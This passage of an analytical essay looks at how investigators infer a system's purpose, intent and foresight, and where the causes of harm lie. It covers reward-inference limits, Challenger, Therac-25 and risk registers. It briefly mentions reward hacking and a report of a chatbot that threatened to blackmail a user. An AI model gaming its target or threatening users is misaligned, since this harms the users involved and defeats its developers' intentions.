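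Alexander answers that he rarely meets anyone who defends a failing system merely by citing the good intentions behind it. Its defenders more often say that it needs more money or that the proposed change would make things worse, and they can be right. Persistence is therefore good evidence of acceptance only when people rejected a workable alternative. Even then, it shows that they tolerated the outcome, not that they intended it.

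The third proposal, from robotelvis's *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (2025), replaces "does" with "rewards" and draws on the writer's experience at two technology companies. Meta described its mission as connecting people, but judged employees on whether users spent more time looking at screens and clicking on advertisements. At Google Search, managers mainly rewarded people for making search useful. robotelvis assumes that no police department rewards officers for shooting innocent people, so such shootings are not a department's purpose. A department may well reward officers for favourable crime statistics, however. One advantage of this approach is that an outsider with access to the performance review criteria can check what a system rewards.

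Commenters on the post found several problems:

- Rewards can be badly chosen. A manager may reward the wrong thing by mistake, just as an AI model's designers may set a target that it can hit in ways they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.
- An observer may look at the wrong level. A political party needs donations to win power and needs power to change the country, so its fundraisers' bonuses reveal only the first step.
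- Some systems receive no rewards. A car has a purpose, but nobody gives it a bonus.
- A project that came out of a compromise, such as California's high-speed railway, may have no single purpose to find.

robotelvis had an answer to the one about levels. An organisation can reasonably reward a step towards its goal, provided that it also rewards the goal itself or checks for the obvious ways of achieving the step without it. If it does neither, its claim to be pursuing the goal is weak. This seems a good rule for auditors, and it would have been useful in the case of the hospital risk score. The hospitals' contracts with insurers rewarded them for controlling costs, so an auditor would have asked whether anything also rewarded them for finding the sickest patients.

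The table compares the readings. A reading passes a case if it does not assign a plainly false purpose or rule out a plainly true one.

| Reading | Cancer hospital | Army in a stalemate | Bus emissions | Iranian intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every regular effect is a purpose | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A system is not for what it constantly fails to do (Beer) | Survives, since most patients recover | Fails if the purpose is to win, survives if it is to hold out | Survives, since the buses carry people | Fails |
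| Behaviour is a guide where structure causes it (Reddy) | Survives | Survives | Doubtful, since a different fleet would emit less | Depends on why the service fails |
| People accept what they knowingly keep | Survives if limited to outcomes they could have changed | Survives with the same limit | Survives as a claim about tolerance only | Survives with the same limit |
| The purpose is what the system rewards (robotelvis) | Survives, though billing may count as a purpose | Survives if promotion goes to effective officers | Survives, since nobody earns more by emitting more | Survives if catching spies advances a career |

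The last two readings are the strongest. Under them, an investigator can say that the company pays its staff for viewing time, or that the authority knew about the emissions and kept the buses, without using the word "purpose" or accusing anyone of wanting harm. Others can check both claims.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

All of these readings try to infer a system's purpose from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such inference has a limit, even for an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which software watches people and tries to infer what they want. People make systematic mistakes, so the software has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it.

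The proof uses three definitions.

- A policy, *π*, specifies the action that the agent takes in each state.
- A reward function, *R*, gives a number from −1 to 1 to every action in every state. It stands for what the agent wants.
- A planner, *p*, is a map from reward functions to policies. Given a reward function, it returns the behaviour that results, including any mistakes.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* together explain a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner returns *π* whatever reward function it receives. With that planner, *p*(*R*) = *π* for every *R*, so the observed behaviour does not rule out any goal.

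Suppose a recommender has two items, a tutorial and a video of people arguing, and always shows the video. Let *R* be a function that assigns 1 to the video and 0 to the tutorial. At least three explanations fit the recommender's behaviour.

| Planner | Score for the video | Score for the tutorial | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score, given *R* | 1 | 0 | The video |
| Picks the lowest score, given −*R* | −1 | 0 | The video |
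| Ignores scores and always shows the video | Any | Any | The video |

In the first row, the recommender's goal favours the video, and the recommender achieves that goal. In the second, its goal is the exact opposite and it is as bad as possible at achieving it, as might happen if a programmer had reversed a sign. In the third, its behaviour doesn't depend on a goal, as when someone has fixed the video in place by hand.

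Watching more users does not rule out any of the three explanations. If the recommender shows the tutorial to subscribers and the video to everyone else, *R* can give 1 to whichever item each group sees and 0 to the other, and all three explanations still fit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment responds to every action. Real observers know less, so they are in a worse position. The ambiguity arises because the theorem places no restriction on the planner. If an observer could assume that the agent always picks the highest score, the explanations in the second and third rows would be ruled out.

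One might favour the first explanation because it is simpler. Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they prefer simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the first explanation is simpler by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can apply one to the other and get the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
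2. Each of the three explanations in the table needs only the policy and a few short instructions, such as "pick the highest score" or "ignore the scores". All three are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Take any other explanation, including the true one. Reversing both its planner and its reward function gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity cannot separate a goal from its opposite.

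They also conjecture that the explanation most people would call reasonable is probably more complex than the three in the table, because it has to record a person's biases in detail. An irrelevant number may sway someone more when they price chocolate than when they price wine, and a full explanation would give the size of each effect. The other steps in the argument depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not make the inference work either.

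An assistant that acts on a reward function that fits the behaviour may still have guessed wrong, and the behaviour does not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

People often agree, though, when they infer one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. One sensible normative assumption rules out the recommender that perfectly pursues the opposite of its goal. Anyone who uses POSIWID to infer a system's purpose from its behaviour therefore assumes that the system is good at achieving its purpose. That assumption is false for the hospital, the army and the intelligence service.

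Designers have an advantage over outside observers because they can look inside the system. In an example from an appendix to the paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Her decision is the same either way. If Alice were a program, someone could read its code to see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

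### Tests that add information

The theorem concerns an observer who sees what a planner does with one reward function. Anyone who can change the reward function and see the result learns something they could not learn by watching alone. For example, an engineer who can set the recommender's scores directly could try two settings.

| Planner | Tutorial 1, video 0 | Tutorial 0, video 1 |
|---|---|---|
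| Picks the highest score | Tutorial | Video |
| Picks the lowest score | Video | Tutorial |
| Ignores scores | Video | Video |

Two trials distinguish the three planners, but they would not distinguish every possible planner. The trials can mislead if the engineer changes a number that the system no longer uses. For example, changing the reward won't affect a model that has finished training until someone retrains it, so its behaviour will seem not to depend on reward. The results are also easy to over-interpret. When Obermeyer and colleagues gave the risk score a new label, it selected different patients. This showed that the model's selections depended on its label, but not what the hospital or the supplier wanted.

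In organisations, changing the reward means changing what earns people money or promotion. If Meta stopped judging employees on viewing time and viewing time then fell, that would be good evidence that the old criteria had sustained it. It would be weaker evidence about what the company's leaders wanted, because staff respond to a bonus whether or not its designer thought it through. If viewing time did not fall, the new reward might have been too small, or too recent for anyone to have acted on it.

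Making an outcome costly helps to distinguish an aim from a side effect. Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Like the bus system, it produces both emissions and transport. If the government taxed emissions and offered both organisations clean equipment at the price of the old, the bus authority would switch, while the department would pay the tax because its aim is to emit.

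The offer of clean equipment matters more than the size of the tax. If no clean bus existed, the authority would pay the tax too and look as though it valued the emissions. A high enough tax would also make the department give up something it wanted. Leah Libresco Sargeant, another reader Alexander quotes, suggests asking whether a system would happily switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. Alexander likes the question but doubts that it always has an answer. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the board and the donors might agree to switch while the chief executive refused. In such cases, the investigator has to ask each group separately.

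**Reporting the outcome and waiting** tests the claim about persistence. The report has to reach somebody with the power to act, and it should include a workable repair, because without one, continued failure may show only that nobody knew what to do. dr_s, a commenter on robotelvis's post, thinks an outcome is effectively approved if everyone has known about it for long enough and had plenty of chances to change it. dr_s concedes that this can be harsh, because the cause is often inertia or confusion about whose job it is to act. Beer's law provides another innocent explanation, since telling regulators about a failure does not give them more ways to respond. An outcome that stops can also mislead, because the people responsible may have stopped it only to escape bad publicity and may bring it back once attention has moved on.

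robotelvis suggests a way to separate some of these cases, which is to see whether the organisation has started to reward people for preventing the outcome. If it has, then continued failure probably means that the problem is hard. If a year has passed and nobody's pay, targets or workload has changed, indifference becomes much more likely.

**Asking who would resist removal** shows who benefits now. Another commenter on that post, ErioirE, gives the example of a complicated tax code, which creates a market for tax advisers and software. Those businesses then oppose simplifying it, although they may have had no part in writing it. In *The Falcondale Collection*, a seminar transcript, Beer describes something similar inside organisations, where computer and maintenance departments that should support the main work start working to preserve themselves, and committees carry on after finishing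 their job. He called this "pathological autopoiesis" (autopoiesis means self-production).

Someone who benefits from a problem is not necessarily causing it. A fire department would have little to do without fires, but Alexander asks whether a city that abolished its department would have fewer fires. People can also resist a change for several reasons. Homeowners often oppose new building nearby, even though permission to build more on a plot usually makes the land more valuable. Alexander takes their opposition as a sign that they care more about other things, such as keeping a quiet suburb quiet, than about high house prices, the common explanation.

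A lack of resistance is just as hard to interpret, because the people who benefit may not know it. The healthier patients whom the risk score moved up the list were probably unaware that they had benefited.

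## Establishing what was intended, foreseen or foreseeable

Investigators cannot tell from an outcome alone what the designers wanted or knew, so they need evidence from before it happened. They have to establish whether anyone intended the outcome, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Designers who call an outcome "unintended" answer only the first question, but many people will take them to mean that nobody foresaw it.

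### Four classes of outcome

Designers intended an outcome if they aimed at it, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. They foresaw and accepted an outcome if they did not aim at it but thought it a real possibility and went ahead. An outcome was foreseeable but not foreseen if nobody making the decision thought of it, although the information and methods of the day could have revealed it with reasonable effort. Any other outcome was unforeseeable at the time.

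| Class | Records that would establish it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Design documents, targets or sales plans that name the outcome as a goal or a step towards one; tests that passed only if it occurred | Challenge the goal. A technical repair is unlikely to last while the people in charge still want the outcome |
| Foreseen and accepted | A risk register entry, test result or complaint that reached a decision-maker before the decision to release or carry on | Reopen the decision. Find out who made it, on what estimate of the harm, and whether the people exposed had a say |
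| Foreseeable but not foreseen | No sign that decision-makers knew, but published research, complaints about similar products or unexamined test results that pointed to the outcome | Repair the product and change the review that missed the outcome |
| Not foreseeable at the time | No warning inside or outside the organisation, and evidence that the relevant discovery or method came later | Repair the product, publish the finding and watch for recurrences |

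An outcome is intended, foreseen or foreseeable for particular people on a particular date. When the developers of the hospital risk score chose spending as their label, researchers already knew about the racial gap in spending. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their proxy obscured the bias. If so, the unequal ranking was foreseeable but not foreseen. Its class changed for the manufacturer when its own records confirmed the 2019 paper's finding, and for hospitals when they learned of the paper. Anyone who then kept using the old score unchanged had accepted the outcome, whatever they had known at the start.

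Deciding what counts as a "reasonable cost" takes judgement. Almost any product justifies an afternoon spent reading published studies, but very few justify a ten-year trial. Courts apply their own tests of foreseeability, which may differ from an engineer's.

Missing records are hard to interpret, because an empty risk register could mean that nobody thought of the hazard or that somebody chose not to write it down. Kroll and colleagues point out that programmers' tools automatically keep a full history of the code, but that software teams record decisions about changing requirements in scattered documents, if at all. An investigator can often find out when a line of code changed but not why. The main exceptions are heavily regulated products such as medical devices and flight controls, whose makers have to trace each requirement through to the code.

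### Why people fail to anticipate

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of these failures in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which names five causes.

- **Ignorance.** People lack the knowledge they would need, sometimes because the situation is too complex or too random. Merton added that time and energy are scarce, so it can be sensible to act before learning everything relevant.
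- **Error.** People misjudge the situation, or assume that something that worked before will work again.
- **The "imperious immediacy of interest".** People want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow.
- **Basic values.** People feel bound to act in a certain way, so they don't ask about the consequences.
- **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes what people do. If a traffic service predicts a jam on the main road, drivers may fill the side streets instead.

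Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of Merton's second cause. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem needed little further scrutiny because it had performed well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

Merton's causes don't correspond neatly to the four classes. Whether ignorance is excusable depends on how easily someone could have corrected it. The third cause is the hardest to classify, because a manager who avoids asking about a side effect has not quite foreseen it but has not innocently missed it either. If the records show that the manager declined an offer to investigate, it seems fair to treat the outcome as accepted.

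Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, cautions that failing to anticipate harm may be a matter of competence or incentives as much as morals. Andrews describes three ways of looking ahead, which also help an investigator to judge what was foreseeable:

1. Look for analogies with earlier technologies, and note where they break down.
2. Study how people do the work now, and ask what will change when the new tool replaces the old one.
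3. Model what will happen when many people use the product at once.

The second method could have helped a hospital that introduced a computer system for doctors' orders to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose significantly because the system did not work as expected in real conditions. Kroll and colleagues mention a quicker exercise, the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This gives people permission to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. An outcome was foreseeable if an hour of this exercise would probably have identified it.

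### What the word "unintended" hides

Unanticipated effects are always unintended, but people can anticipate an effect without intending it. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy, but expects it and advises against driving. In 2015 the policy scholar Frank de Zwart traced how "unintended" had largely replaced "unanticipated", the word in Merton's title, partly because Merton's own later work treated the two as synonyms.

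De Zwart complained that the newer word, "unintended", makes foreseen harms look like surprises. One of his examples is China's one-child policy, which many scholars have blamed for an unintended shortage of girls. Officials had expected the shortage and discouraged research on it. He thought the confusion suits both policy analysts, who can announce a discovery, and policymakers, who avoid explaining why they went ahead.

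*Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) applies this argument to technology. It describes a conversation between a feminist scholar and a colleague enthusiastic about "smart cities", where sensors and central software manage services such as traffic. He likes the idea of clearing the road for ambulances. She raises mass surveillance, the risk that one hack could disrupt a whole city, the environmental cost of the sensors, and the long wait that patients would still face at the hospital. He agrees that there are always unintended consequences and considers the matter closed.

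Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" now often refers to effects that designers can anticipate but regard as someone else's job. They call this the "angel trick", after theorist Donna Haraway's "god trick", in which people claim to see everything from no particular viewpoint. Someone using the angel trick claims authority over one small area and is therefore powerless and blameless everywhere else. In the story, the enthusiast says that surveillance is a matter for policymakers and that hospitals have a separate budget.

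The conversation is a composite of several that Parvin and Pollock have had, so it shows how people can use the phrase "unintended consequence" but not how often they do. Their argument is strongest for systems that nobody has built yet. Once somebody has named an effect and the designer has agreed that it is likely, the effect is foreseen, and a designer who then calls it an unintended consequence is admitting to expecting it.

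Designers can probably keep using the word "unintended", because it can be accurate and informative. Parvin and Pollock concede that outsiders cannot know designers' intentions, but designers can know their own, and good records can support what they say. When the word is accurate, a product's owners are likely to accept a repair that keeps its benefits, just as the bus authority would accept clean buses. The distinction between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it also matters in ethics. The traditional principle of double effect sometimes permits a person to cause a foreseen harm that is neither their aim nor a means to it. But the act must also be otherwise acceptable, and the good achieved must be important enough to justify the harm, so calling a harm "unintended" addresses only one of the three conditions.

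Another advantage of the phrase "unintended consequences" is that people talk more freely when they are not defending themselves. Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with strong safety records tend to investigate failures in order to improve the system, and do not rely mainly on blaming individuals. But these organisations also make clear who is accountable for each decision, and the phrase does not do that.

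A lack of intention also does not settle who is responsible. *Digital complicity* (2018) discusses Facebook's executives, who did not mean to build a platform for Russian propaganda but were preoccupied with growth. It argues that people in this position can be complicit in a harm without being mainly responsible for it.

Calling an outcome "unintended" does little harm if the writer also says who foresaw it and when. For example, "unintended, but in the risk register from March" is a fair description. "Unintended" alone is adequate only if the reader already knows those details.

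### Calling a failure a bug

People generally blame someone for a harm if that person caused it by acting faultily. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the word "bug", which covers errors in modelling, design and coding, hides the fault and so serves as an excuse. Programmers say that every large program has bugs, so a particular bug seems like a natural hazard, and nobody takes responsibility for it.

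*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses from a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Nobody intended the programming errors. But a manufacturer that knows software always contains errors can foresee that its own will, even if it cannot say where. Bugs may seem excusable because everyone expects them, but that expectation is also a reason to prepare for them, for example by adding a mechanical safeguard that does not depend on the software.

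Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, whose authors include Nissenbaum, extend the argument to machine learning. In 1996 it may have been obvious that calling an error inevitable was a ploy. The claim is more plausible for a statistical model, since even the best ones make mistakes, and developers are right to be suspicious of one that scores 100%. Cooper and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that developers can excuse in this way:

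- A faulty premise, such as the assumption that a person's face can reveal criminality. A model can beat chance on such a task and still support no sound conclusion.
- An individual error by a model that performs as well as promised overall.
- Performance that turns out to be much worse than promised.

A model for detecting skin cancer might be 94% accurate in testing. If it is as accurate in use, its developers can say that they expected the mistakes. If it is much less accurate, they can call the shortfall a bug, so in both cases nobody is held accountable for the patients it misdiagnosed.

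Simple arithmetic weakens both excuses. If clinics use the model on 1,000 patients who resemble those in the test, the developers should expect about 60 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 7.5, so the total should fall between roughly 45 and 75 about 95% of the time. A total of 64 would be unremarkable, but 90 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials, so the developers would have to look for a cause, such as a different mix of patients or a flawed test.

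The 60 expected errors need a different response. Nobody could have named the patients in advance, and some errors may have been inevitable, but the developers foresaw the number and chose to accept it when they released the model. It is fair to ask them why 6% was low enough, how many of the errors were missed cancers, and what the clinics did to catch them.

Cooper and colleagues also observe that the range of errors considered inevitable changes over time. When better debugging tools appear, a bug that programmers once had to tolerate can become a sign of negligence. New technology can also lead people to consider more errors inevitable, as machine learning has.

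### Hazards that people knew about before the disaster

Kroll and colleagues argue that industrial disasters usually involve hazards that people knew well beforehand but did not act on because of social, political and economic pressures, although these disasters are often regarded as freak accidents in systems too complex for anyone to predict.

Their central case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened an O-ring, a rubber seal, in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

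The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, noted that the shuttle had returned safely and judged the risk acceptable. Damage that the original design did not allow for gradually became normal, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

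The case is hard to classify because some engineers foresaw a disaster, while the managers knew about the hazard but accepted it on a much lower estimate of the danger. The evidence for a higher estimate already existed. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights. It found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The managers therefore foresaw the hazard and could have foreseen its size.

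Silicon Valley Bank's records are easier to interpret. Its risk department ran a stress test with the bank's own models and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues also note that studies had judged the pulse oximeter's poor performance in Black patients acceptable long before the US regulator issued a formal alert in 2021.

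These cases support the claim that foresight is often available, but they don't show how often, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster. Large organisations receive many warnings, and histories rarely cover the ones that come to nothing. Kroll and colleagues also repeat the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have designed it out. That view is hard to reconcile with their main claim unless the people who foresaw the failure did not control the design, as was the case at Thiokol.

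An organisation that already had the warning needed a way for it to affect the decision, and better forecasting would have helped little. Kroll and colleagues suggest that organisations agree in advance that certain concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to win the same argument each time under deadline pressure.

### Whose intentions count: the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, after a summit in 2023. Its first full edition, in January 2025, divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It described malfunctions as a source of unintended harm, and noted that serious risks can arise even when users intend no harm.

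Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objected that this leaves unclear whose intentions and responsibilities matter. Ordinary chatbot users cannot be expected to spot the system's inherent faults. Once a kind of malfunction is known, however, developers can foresee it, and Dobbe holds that they and the organisations deploying the system should be responsible for preventing the harm. A description centred on users' intentions could shift that responsibility onto users, who are least able to carry it.

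The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps the three categories. Malfunctions now cover reliability and loss of control, while bias, which the 2025 edition included, falls outside the new report's narrower scope. The executive summary describes reliability problems by what systems do, such as fabricating information or producing flawed code, without mentioning anyone's intentions. Bengio and colleagues do, however, define misalignment as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. For example, they call a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user misaligned because nobody intended such outputs.

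This partly answers Dobbe, whom the report lists as an informal reviewer. It names the groups whose intentions might count but leaves the choice between them to context. It does not say who should have foreseen the behaviour.

There is still a good case for the categories in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Malicious users adapt when a developer blocks them and faults do not, so the two call for different defences. The "systemic" category covers harms from widespread use, such as lost jobs, that can occur even when every product works properly. A developer can also be to blame for a malfunction, just as the maker of a faulty heater can be to blame for a fire it did not intend. The report tied malfunctions to ordinary product safety, and its list of failures included faulty design, faulty implementation and missing safety features.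 It is also a scientific review that makes no specific policy recommendations, so assigning responsibility is arguably outside its scope.

Dobbe's point still applies to anyone who relies on the report by Bengio and colleagues, which states that current techniques cannot reduce failure rates to the level that many high-stakes settings require. A developer who has read this and sells a system for such a setting may not intend the failures, but cannot claim they were unforeseen.

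### How judgements of intention and foresight go wrong

Even with good records, reviewers can misjudge what people intended. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two stories. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

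The chairman has the same aim, knowledge and indifference in both stories. Yet 82% of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In 2018 a large replication project, Many Labs 2, repeated the comparison with almost 8,000 people and found a bigger difference.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally, while some critics think the wish to blame someone distorts people's answers. An investigator does not need to settle this, because under the four-way classification both chairmen foresaw and accepted the side effect. If a reviewer writes "intended" in the first case, the company can easily deny it, and people will argue about whether anyone wanted the harm when the company should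 be explaining why it accepted it.

Foresight is also easy to misjudge. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Participants who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Participants told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38%, compared with 21% among those who were not told the result.

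In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could have paid for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the precaution worthwhile. More than half of those who knew a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking it. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

Dated records help with both problems because they let a reviewer answer narrow questions instead of relying on a broad impression. To limit the effect that Knobe found, the reviewer can avoid the word "intentionally" and record separately the aim stated in the documents, what each decision-maker had been told by the date of the decision, and what they then did. The reviewer can also imagine the same file with a beneficial side effect. If they would not call the benefit intended, they should not call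 the harm intended either.

To limit hindsight bias, someone outside the review can remove everything dated after the decision from the file and give the rest to people who don't know what happened. These readers estimate the chance of each listed hazard and say whether they would have gone ahead. This works only if the file includes the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose a risk register held 200 entries marked "serious" and three came true. An investigator who picks out one of the three will think the team ignored an obvious danger, although only 1.5% of the "serious" entries came true.

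Register entries are more useful when they are specific. "Possible bias" fits almost any later result. "A 20% chance that error rates differ by more than five percentage points between groups" shows later reviewers how seriously the team took the hazard, and gives the team something to test before release. But a specific entry is also good evidence that the team knew about the risk. If a company punishes whoever wrote down the risk and spares colleagues who wrote nothing, staff will probably put much less useful information in the next register. Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations can produce documents mainly to look compliant, and that many irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none.

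## Locating the cause: the build, the specification, the interactions or the goal

Designers can know what they intended and foresaw and still not know what to repair, because the same harm could come from a broken part, a badly written requirement, two sound parts that clash, or an aim that no design can pursue safely. It is safer to check for all four causes, even after finding one. Investigators who stop at the first cause they find will often stop at a broken part, because it can be tested on a bench, and may miss the others.

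| Question | Evidence | Repair if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system depart from its specification? | A comparison of the requirements with the code, parts and test records; the behaviour of other copies | Correct the part or the code, and the test that missed it |
| Was the specification wrong? | A replay in which the system meets every requirement and the harm still occurs; what users and other affected people needed | Rewrite the requirement |
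| Did parts that each worked interact unsafely? | Logs from several parts on one timeline; tests of the whole system; what each team assumed about the other parts | Change the connections, for example by adding feedback or removing conflicting commands |
| Does the goal itself produce the harm? | Contracts, targets and sales plans; harm that survives several redesigns; repairs that managers turned down because of the goal | Change the goal or put a limit on it |

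The order starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. An engineer can compare a product with its specification using documents and a test bench, but finding out how a sales target shaped a design usually takes contracts, emails and interviews.

An accident can have more than one of these causes, because most accidents need several conditions at once. As Leveson explains in *An STPA Primer* (2013), a fire needs a flammable material, a source of ignition and oxygen, and removing any of them prevents it. An investigator who finds the source of ignition has therefore found something worth removing, but does not yet know whether the flammable material should have been there.

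The line between a wrong specification and an unsafe interaction is often blurred. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which stayed on board until tow trucks came. Both the devices and the ferries had worked correctly. One could call this a specification error, since a better requirement would have mentioned ferries. Asking about interactions is still useful, because someone reading only the device's requirements would probably have found nothing wrong.

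There needs to be a limit on when to blame the goal, or people could blame every accident on the wish to have the product at all. A reasonable test is to imagine that the build, the specification and the interactions are as good as current engineering allows. The goal is at fault if the harm would remain, or if the goal gives people a reason to reject the repairs that would remove the harm.

### Faults, errors and failures

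Computer engineers have a standard vocabulary for tracing a failure back to its cause. It comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues.

- A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers deviates from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the cause of an error, as far as people can judge.

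"Error" has a narrower meaning here than in "error framing". The EVE Online update that stopped thousands of computers from starting shows how a fault, an error and a failure differ. The fault was an instruction that removed the wrong boot.ini file. It was dormant until somebody installed the update, and then it produced an error, the missing file. The computer kept running because it needed the file only at start-up. The failure occurred when the owner next switched it on.

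Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites the bad data or never uses it. When a component does fail, its failure acts as a fault in the system that contains it, and the chain from fault to error to failure begins again one level up. Investigators can follow this chain in either direction, but they have to decide where to stop, because the definition of a fault doesn't set a stopping point.

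Avižienis and colleagues allow for wrong specifications as well as faulty builds. They define correct service by the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do, and treat the written specification as only a description of that function. A service can therefore comply with the specification and still fail. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

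Their classification also includes deliberate faults without malice. These are bad decisions, usually trade-offs that developers make to save money, preserve performance or make a system easier to use. The developers typically do not realise the decision is a fault until something goes wrong. This category helps with the question about goals because an investigator who finds one of these faults can ask what the developers were trading safety against.

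Operators' mistakes count as faults from outside the system, but Avižienis and colleagues point out that an outside fault usually does harm only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. Investigators who find that an operator pressed the wrong button therefore still need to find out why pressing it could do so much damage.

The vocabulary is less useful when an outcome results from a system doing what it was meant to do. If the hospital risk score was meant to predict spending, for example, there was no fault to trace.

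### Hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers divide this work between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, where a malfunction is a departure from the design intent. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Zhao (2026) explains in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on safety terms in Chinese engineering, that these hazards come from insufficient functions, limited performance and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

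Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. If a short circuit in the radar caused the braking, the hazard falls under ISO 26262. If the radar correctly detected a metal bridge but the software classified it as a stopped lorry, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. In this second case, the specification was insufficient if nobody had considered bridges, and better requirements would solve the problem. If the radar cannot reliably distinguish a bridge from a lorry, the performance was insufficient, and the car needs another sensor or limits on where it may use the function.

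A fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 shows why carmakers need both standards. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that US accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry and that it could not do so. They also found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods, contrary to Tesla's own guidance. A search for malfunctions would have found very little. ISO 21448 covers hazards like the system's limited vision and the driver's inattention.

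Both standards start from a function the manufacturer has already decided to offer, so neither is a good tool for questioning that decision.

*Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design* (Walsh, Dong and Tumer, 2019) extends the idea beyond safety. It defines unintended consequences as behaviours that nobody deliberately designed into a system, but that occur even while it is operating nominally, that is, without having failed. The warming caused by petrol engines qualifies, because even an engine in perfect condition emits carbon dioxide. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill does not, because several of the rig's safety mechanisms failed.

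This definition is narrower than the ordinary one, which also counts a leak from a broken pipe as unintended. The narrower sense helps investigators because it picks out the outcomes that maintenance cannot prevent. But it can be hard to apply. Walsh and colleagues list the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge among their examples, although few people would describe a collapsing bridge as operating nominally. They presumably include it because the trouble began with wind acting on a sound structure.

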